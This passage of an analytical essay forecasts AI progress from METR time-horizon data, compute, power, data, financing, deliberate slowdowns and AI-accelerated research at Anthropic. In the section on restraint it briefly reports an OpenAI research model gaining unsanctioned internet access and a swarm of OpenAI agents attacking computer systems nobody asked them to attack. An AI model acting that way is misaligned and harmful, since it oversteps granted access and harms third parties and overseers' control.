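METR fits an exponential by default. It argues that there has been no sign of slowing, and that when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a sensible reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from early 2026, fitted four curves to METR's results: a plain exponential, two that grow faster and one that levels off. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, on average, and one of the faster curves got there in December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached even one month. The analysis also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a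 particular date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, which means the data contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

A single new model can't settle this either, though people often treat it as if it could. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong listed METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user called that strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. No model reached four hours by then, but Naam gives that horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The curve was therefore a few months early, a much smaller error than GPT-5's result had seemed to imply.

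### The early-2026 dispute over the slope

In the first months of 2026, forecasters argued about whether growth had really sped up or only received a temporary push. Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier.

Part of the argument was about reliability. On METR's chart, the 50% horizon was rising steeply while the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its old slope, as if models were attempting longer tasks without becoming more dependable. But METR (2026) had warned in January that the two figures aren't independent. Both come from one fitted curve with two adjustable numbers, position and steepness, so results at one end of the curve also change the other end.

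In March METR tested how much this mattered for Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks, by replacing its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The original curve had been shallow mainly because of a few failures on easy tasks. METR also found that giving every model's curve the same steepness best predicted unseen results. With equal steepness, the 50% and 80% horizons must grow at the same rate, so at least part of the divergence between them was an artefact of the fitting.

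Others accepted that growth was faster but expected it to slow again soon, because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third to about eleven times. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. On this account, the horizon would go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027, without losing the gains already made.

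Mythos then arrived about two months after Opus 4.6, with about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's own capabilities index. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke or a company catching up with its rivals, an unusually large training run, general skills that had begun to carry over to longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd preferred the first two, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Developers can't repeat such an increase in size every few months. Unlike most people in the dispute, Todd also named two tests in advance: whether Mythos would reach six hours at 80% reliability, and whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the trend.

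The tests gave different results. Naam's figure of four hours falls short of six, but Anthropic's later models stayed above the old trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's November estimate put these models' pace at 1.9 times the earlier pace, up from 1.7 times in an estimate that excluded the newest unreleased models.

People still disagree about how much of this was a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the trend lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The difference matters for long forecasts because a jump worth six months of progress would bring every later date forward by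 six months, while a slope 1.63 times as steep would make something five years away arrive in about three.

So far, the forecast of a slowdown has failed. By November 2026 the doubling time should have been on its way back to seven months, but METR measured 3.6 months. The forecasters' reasoning about why growth from reinforcement learning would weaken may still have been correct, but they assumed that nothing would replace it. Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining had started to improve again at OpenAI. According to Infobae, METR is confident that the speed-up at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in compute, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research.

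The later data have weaknesses too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to resolve. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who found the report "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence.

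Records of real work give a more mixed picture. OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 13% of those needing four to eight. By October both rates had at least doubled. Fitting a curve of METR's type to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's estimate but faster than the older figure of seven months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these values are far below the two task ranges and depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. They are a poor basis for concluding that reliability has stalled, which is a good reason to measure reliability on short tasks directly.

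### Signs of a broken trend

A forecaster should decide what would count as a break before the next results come in. Suppose two trend lines start at 27 hours, one doubling every 3.6 months and the other every seven. They differ by a factor of two after seven months and a factor of four after 15. If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of two either way, only the 15-month gap is large enough to separate them cleanly. By then, in February 2028, the faster line is at about 470 hours and the slower one at about 120. One disappointing model next spring would be weak evidence of a break, but three in a row from different companies, each further below the line, would be strong evidence, provided the test still has tasks long enough to show the difference.

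A real break in the trend should also appear in other kinds of measures. If the time horizon flattens while success on OpenAI's internal tasks keeps rising, the most likely explanation is a problem with the time-horizon test. If both flatten, along with an index such as Epoch AI's, progress has probably slowed.

Rising costs can be an earlier sign that a trend will break. When each step up needs a model several times as expensive as the last, developers can sustain the trend for a while by spending more, but it may break suddenly when they stop increasing their spending. Mythos looked like an example in the spring. The November evidence from Anthropic points the other way, since progress there sped up without faster growth in compute.

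These checks can't replace an explanation of why the line has been rising. Doubling every seven months gives 1.7 doublings a year, while doubling every 3.6 months gives 3.3. Anyone who extends the faster line should be able to explain where the extra 1.6 doublings came from and why to expect them again next year. A one-off increase in reinforcement learning justifies extending the line only until that increase ends. Better research methods might support it for longer, and growth in spending supports it for as long as someone will fund that growth.

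How far ahead a trend can be extended depends on what is known about the inputs that drive it. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation and it has no confidence in the conclusion. This gives some support for extending the trend through 2027, but extending it to 2031 requires a separate argument about each input.

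## Checking whether money, hardware, power and data can keep growing

Anything that grows by a constant factor every year eventually reaches an impossible size, so a forecaster needs to check whether that happens within the forecast period or long after it. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates that if OpenAI's workforce kept growing at its recent rate, the company would have 32 billion employees in July 2047, about four times the number of people now alive. The paper calls such numbers ridiculous.

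To audit an input, a forecaster needs to know how fast its use has grown, how much of it could be available, when the two meet, and what developers could use instead. The meeting date comes from

T = ln(K/X) / ln(g/k)

where T is the number of years left, X is current use, K is the current ceiling, g is the factor by which use grows each year, and k is the factor by which the ceiling grows. A fixed ceiling has k = 1. Most real ceilings move.

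### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, is the best-known assessment of this kind. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether physical limits would stop this growth before 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then.

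| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power spread over many US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as signals pass through the network and between chips. Many training steps have to happen in order, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, then chip supply.

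Forecasts of power demand need to account for efficiency gains and longer training runs, because scaling power in proportion to compute can make a large run look impossible. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed, which is more than a tenth of all US generating capacity. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about six gigawatts.

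So far the schedule has roughly held. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If record runs grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would reach the 2030 figure in early 2029. It is less clear whether the best models need record runs, since Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations.

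### Chips, memory and power in 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing very fast, but more slowly than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Memory is a growing part of the problem. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip now makes up 63% of the chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Samsung, one of the few companies that make it, expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Shortages also raise spending without adding compute. When Meta raised its 2026 budget to as much as $145 billion, part of the increase was due to higher component prices,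 as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* noted.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One of the record holders, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a joint study with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

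Long construction times make it harder to expand the power supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that new gas or solar supply takes three to five years from the decision to build, so developers would have to commit to much of the supply for a 2030 training run by 2027. Late delivery has already affected spending on computing capacity. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The shortfall is small and covers only one quarter, but it shows that having the money doesn't guarantee getting capacity on time.

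### When the leading companies run out of room

The leading AI companies have been growing partly by increasing their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI's compute can't keep growing faster than the total indefinitely, because its share can't exceed 100%.

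Suppose the two companies started at 20% and could never exceed 80%, since other firms need chips too. Then K/X is 4. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, T = ln(4) / ln(4/3), or 4.8 years, so they reach the ceiling in late 2030. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold, in line with recent chip sales, they reach it at the end of 2028. If their own growth also slows to threefold, the date moves to 2033. All these growth rates are plausible, but the dates span almost five years because the result depends on the small gap between the two rates. A forecaster should publish the range, not just the middle date.

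Hitting this ceiling would slow the leading companies' growth to the world's rate, perhaps 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth from there, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up the whole economy.

When a bottleneck appears, prices rise and people change what they do, which calculations like these leave out. The hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Designs have also changed in response. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while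 raw compute grew only 2.6-fold, so counting chips alone would have understated the growth.

However, substitution takes time. Software can change in weeks, but a memory factory takes years to build, and no amount of money will get a new power station finished by next spring. A shortage in 2027 may well be gone by 2030, so a forecast needs to assess shortages separately for each year.

### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow everything else

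The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of the total, which is why some forecasters had expected progress to slow again. If the total grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold, reinforcement learning's share grows 2.5-fold a year. A share that starts at 1% would rise to 2.5% after one year, then to 6%, 16% and 39%, and to nearly 100% in the fifth year. For a developer that starts at 10%, the share would reach 100% in about two and a half years.

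Developers could also shift compute from experiments to training. Most research compute goes to experiments, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose model of compute slowdowns is discussed below, assume in one calculation that training uses only about a tenth of the total. On that assumption, moving all research compute to training would allow a one-time tenfold increase, but it would end the experiments that produce better methods. Efficiency gains help more. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating attempts at tasks, so improvements that make agents cheaper to run also make this training cheaper.

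### Whether the data will run out

The argument that AI will run out of text is mostly right for text written by people. When developers balance model size against data in the usual way, the data needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers therefore need twice as much data each year. But Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and expected it to grow by only 50% by 2030.

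In Epoch AI's figures, a training run of 6 × 10^28 operations corresponds to 400 trillion tokens. If the tokens needed grow with the square root of compute, a pretraining run as large as Grok 4's needs about 37 trillion, well within the available supply. If that number doubled each year, in under four years it would pass the 500 trillion tokens available before duplicates and low-quality text are removed. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 730 trillion.

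Developers can work around a shortage of text by training on the same text more than once or by adding images, video and audio, which Epoch AI thought might triple the supply. Counting these and allowing for quality, it estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030. The training run it judged feasible would need more than the low estimate but far less than the high one, so this range alone does little to show whether data will limit growth.

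Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, could add much more, and the case for it is strongest where something outside the model can check the result. If a model writes a thousand proofs and a program rejects the 990 that fail, the remaining ten are good data even though no person wrote them. The objection that a model can't learn new facts about the world from its own guesses is weak in such cases but serious for synthetic text in general, and training on unfiltered output may also copy the model's mistakes.

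Reinforcement learning produces its own data in much the same way, so the supply depends on having enough good tasks and the compute to attempt them. This largely removes the data limit in mathematics and programming, but helps far less with work that is hard to score. A data shortage would therefore probably make progress more uneven across fields before stopping it. There is little sign of a general shortage yet, since OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026 and METR found no major data obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months.

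### What a compute slowdown would do to ability

To turn slower compute growth into a forecast of ability, someone has to say how the two are connected. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how good the algorithms are. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The second equation is a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate: λ is how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the research budget, then

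growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ is constant. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the horizon halves as well.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms barely differ. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattens a little at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

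Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this moves a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, the date on the plain trend, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the flattening line may indicate, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

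The model's most important assumption is that only compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out any large speed-up from AI doing the research, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. METR's evidence from Anthropic fits poorly with the assumption, because progress there sped up without faster growth in compute, which strict proportionality between the two doesn't allow.

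The projected dates are also outdated, because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the one-month horizon at 50% arrives in September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it. The proportional rule is still useful for estimating progress after that. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate drops by about a third, and a doubling time of 3.6 months lengthens to about five and a half. Progress would be clearly slower, but still faster than the trend of 2019 to 2025.

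### Money as an input

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, while Nvidia's chief executive, quoted in The Information, puts it at as much as $50 billion. Most of the money comes through the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their investment rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect a nearly flat $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

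That plateau deserves some suspicion. The consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts who missed by that much within the year probably don't know what 2029 will look like.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this investment from what they earn. Epoch AI found that investment by five hyperscalers was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, investment would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies are profitable, but further growth in their investment depends on savings, lenders and shareholders.

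Eventually customers have to cover the cost. If companies keep spending $1.1 trillion a year on equipment that wears out, the annual cost of wear eventually reaches $1.1 trillion too, and the equipment has to bring in at least that much plus running costs. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites an earlier estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that AI needed $600 billion of annual revenue, when it was earning $50 to 100 billion. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's revenue passed an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's was above $40 billion in August, so these two companies alone are now near the top of that range.

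To justify the whole $1.1 trillion by themselves, those two would need almost thirteen times their current revenue. That would take a bit over two years if revenue triples annually, as OpenAI's just has, and almost four if it doubles. Some of the equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so the two companies' revenue doesn't have to cover all of it, but that revenue also has to pay their staff. Continued investment at this level seems possible but leaves very little room for a disappointing year.

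In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become so complex, circular and opaque that trouble in one place could spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and estimates their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private lenders have become more selective about data-centre deals.

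Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the best case on the other side. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to fund data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders accepted this largely because bigger companies backed the payments. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of a $34.5 billion loan for chips, and Google provided similar backing for the buildings. Even so, investors lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

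This is good evidence that finance won't be the first limit in the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Broadcom and Google's own sales depend on the boom they are insuring, so their guarantees would be worth least when everybody needed them. The Bank of England makes a similar point. Credit can also disappear within a month, whereas supplies of chips and power tend to tighten gradually.

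The world's stock of AI compute could keep growing even if funding collapsed. Suppose chip purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips get 30% better value annually, and nobody scraps old ones. If spending then goes flat, the stock still grows by about 80% in the first year and 60% in the second, with the growth rate gradually falling towards 30%. If spending suddenly halves instead, the stock still grows by about 40% in the first year. Researchers would also keep their existing chips, models and methods, and bankrupt owners might sell capacity cheaply.

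A crash would stop the next round of giant sites and any developer that depends on new investment, and it would delay record training runs by years. It could therefore turn continued growth into a slowdown quite easily, but only a long crash with little progress in algorithms would produce a stall.

### Deliberate restraint

Developers can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did in two pauses that are now over. It announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

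In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a policy of slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development faster than safety work could follow, and pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an agreement that includes China.

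A second essay, on November 30, turned this into principles for legislation. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, which Amodei prefers to a cap on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

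A single six-week delay moves later dates in a forecast by about six weeks without changing the growth rate, but a wait that applies to every generation of models slows growth. If a company produces a major new model every six months and loses 75 days each time, the cycle grows to about eight and a half months, and a 3.6-month doubling time becomes 5.1 months. That is close to the worst case, because work with older models would continue during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely show up in the data. A threshold on ability is the only one of these measures that could cause a stall, because it could stop frontier progress until safety research caught up.

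Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay, but the governments that would have to enforce its proposal did not. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

Others object that the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful to control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right about the lead, a slowdown in one country would mostly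 change which country is ahead.

On present commitments, restraint is likely to delay progress by only weeks or a few months through 2027. This could change faster than any other input, since one serious accident might prompt restraint that written arguments have not. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a turn in investor sentiment, along with shortages of chips or energy, among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. Forecasters should also record announced delays, because a deliberate pause looks the same as a stall on a chart.

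## Estimating how far AI research speeds itself up

Money, chips and power determine how much compute developers can use, and algorithms determine how much ability they get from it. People used to do all the research that improves algorithms, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing part of it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much AI speeds up that improvement, and whether this effect will grow or fade.

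### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. They fix a level of performance and compare how much training compute the best methods needed to reach it in different years. If a result that took 10^25 operations one year takes 10^24 the next, algorithms have become ten times as efficient. Multiplying a model's training compute by this efficiency gain gives its effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed to match the model's performance.

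Ho and colleagues made the best-known older estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which newer models could get more performance from each weight and each token. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14), which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

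That estimate was based on how well models predicted text, so it left out what reinforcement learning and reasoning add. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, used benchmark scores on a common scale and found a gain of about sixfold a year, which halves the compute needed roughly every four and a half months. The rise from 2.8 to six isn't a clean measurement of acceleration, because the two estimates measured performance differently.

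Under both methods, any gain that compute can't explain counts as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data, and outsiders often have to guess the compute. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Suppose older algorithms would have needed 10^27 operations to match a new model. If outsiders think the model used 5 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^26, they will underestimate the algorithmic gain as twofold when it was tenfold.

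If the error were the same size every year, the estimated growth rate wouldn't change, so Kaplan's correction raises it only if the overestimates have been growing. Outsiders can't check Kaplan's claim, which also suits a company whose chief executive prefers limits on AI ability over a cap on compute. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

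### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Research feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. Let A be how good the algorithms are and R the total research effort by people and machines. In the model of idea production that Whitfill and colleagues used,

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

where k is a constant, λ is again how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If better algorithms make AI more useful for research, so that R rises in proportion to A^φ, this becomes

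growth rate of A = k × A^(λφ − β)

The ratio r = λφ/β measures the strength of the loop. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes five months. In one case, each doubling makes the next 1.6 times as hard but also doubles useful research effort, so each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. In the other, each doubling makes the next twice as hard and multiplies useful research effort by only 1.5.

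| Doubling of A | Months, loop speeds up (r = 1.5) | Months, loop fades (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Third | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| All five | 17 | 48 |

Both cases assume that only AI adds effort, but companies also hire people and buy chips, which keeps a weak loop from dying out. If those inputs grow steadily and r is below 1, A eventually grows 1/(1 − r) times as fast as it would have without AI's help, or 2.4 times as fast for the fading loop in the table. We therefore can't tell from an observed doubling in the pace of progress alone whether the loop will run away.

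### Two models of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could take over the coding in AI research. It treats "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, as a separate ability that improves with effective compute and can exceed that of the best human researcher. Better taste gets more out of the same experiments, so in this model a shortage of compute slows research less.

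Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model in February 2026, with eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has dozens. It leaves out time horizons and taste. AI automates a fraction f of research work, which rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and people spend all their time on the rest. Human labour L then counts as

L / (1 − f)

so automating 90% of the work makes researchers ten times as productive and automating 99% makes them a hundred times as productive. With deliberately conservative assumptions, Kwa's median date for more than 99% automation was late 2032.

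Kwa's model is easier to check, and a reader can see which assumption produces which result. But if taste can go far beyond the human level, it leaves out the part of the loop that matters most in the long run. Both models also need a value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well. Both came out before the strongest evidence on how much AI is already helping.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

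That evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, training compute, lines of code and spending on AI agents.

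METR took no payment but accepted free tokens for its analysis. Anthropic denied a few requests and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

In the main public measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking into account evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged overall that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, and that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising.

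When METR included every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make 1.9 too high, or those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals, which would make 1.4 too low. A forecast for the whole industry should probably start nearer 1.4, since 1.9 compares one company with its own past.

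METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the research organisation 80,000 Hours, says that hiring, new data or a big breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since progress sped up in about October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours.

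AI still contributes mostly by assisting people. Anthropic's own figures show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research from start to finish, under supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

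METR's tentative finding of no major bottleneck over the next 12 months also covers the compute that researchers need for experiments.

Outsiders can rely on these findings only to a limited extent because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report of about 100 pages, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

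McCandlish's reason is decent, but outsiders still can't test the 80%. They can partly test the doubling, and Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tried to do this with public data. He expected to undermine METR's result but came away convinced. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that Anthropic sped up than about what caused it.

Anthropic's statements have also moved closer to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the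 company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Part of the speed-up could be the one-off jump at Mythos. After allowing for it, Toby Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times the old rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. This is true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

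*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation that is harder to answer. Anthropic's scores may have sped up in late 2025 because it got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index also started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and when agents were far too weak to do research. Anthropic's release of a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its scores sped up, counts against this explanation, though Anthropic may not have scaled up that training until later.

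Spending may also explain part of the speed-up. According to Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, but their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR excludes training compute, but that doesn't fully address their finding, because research spending also pays for staff and experiments.

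OpenAI attributes its own acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute, which differs from METR's account of Anthropic. Research programmes can take years to produce results, so the coding agents of 2026 may have contributed little to a breakthrough that year. OpenAI expects this to change, and wrote in November that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's account is no easier to check than METR's, and they could both be right, but the difference between them is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to the whole industry.

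### How much faster the researchers would have to be

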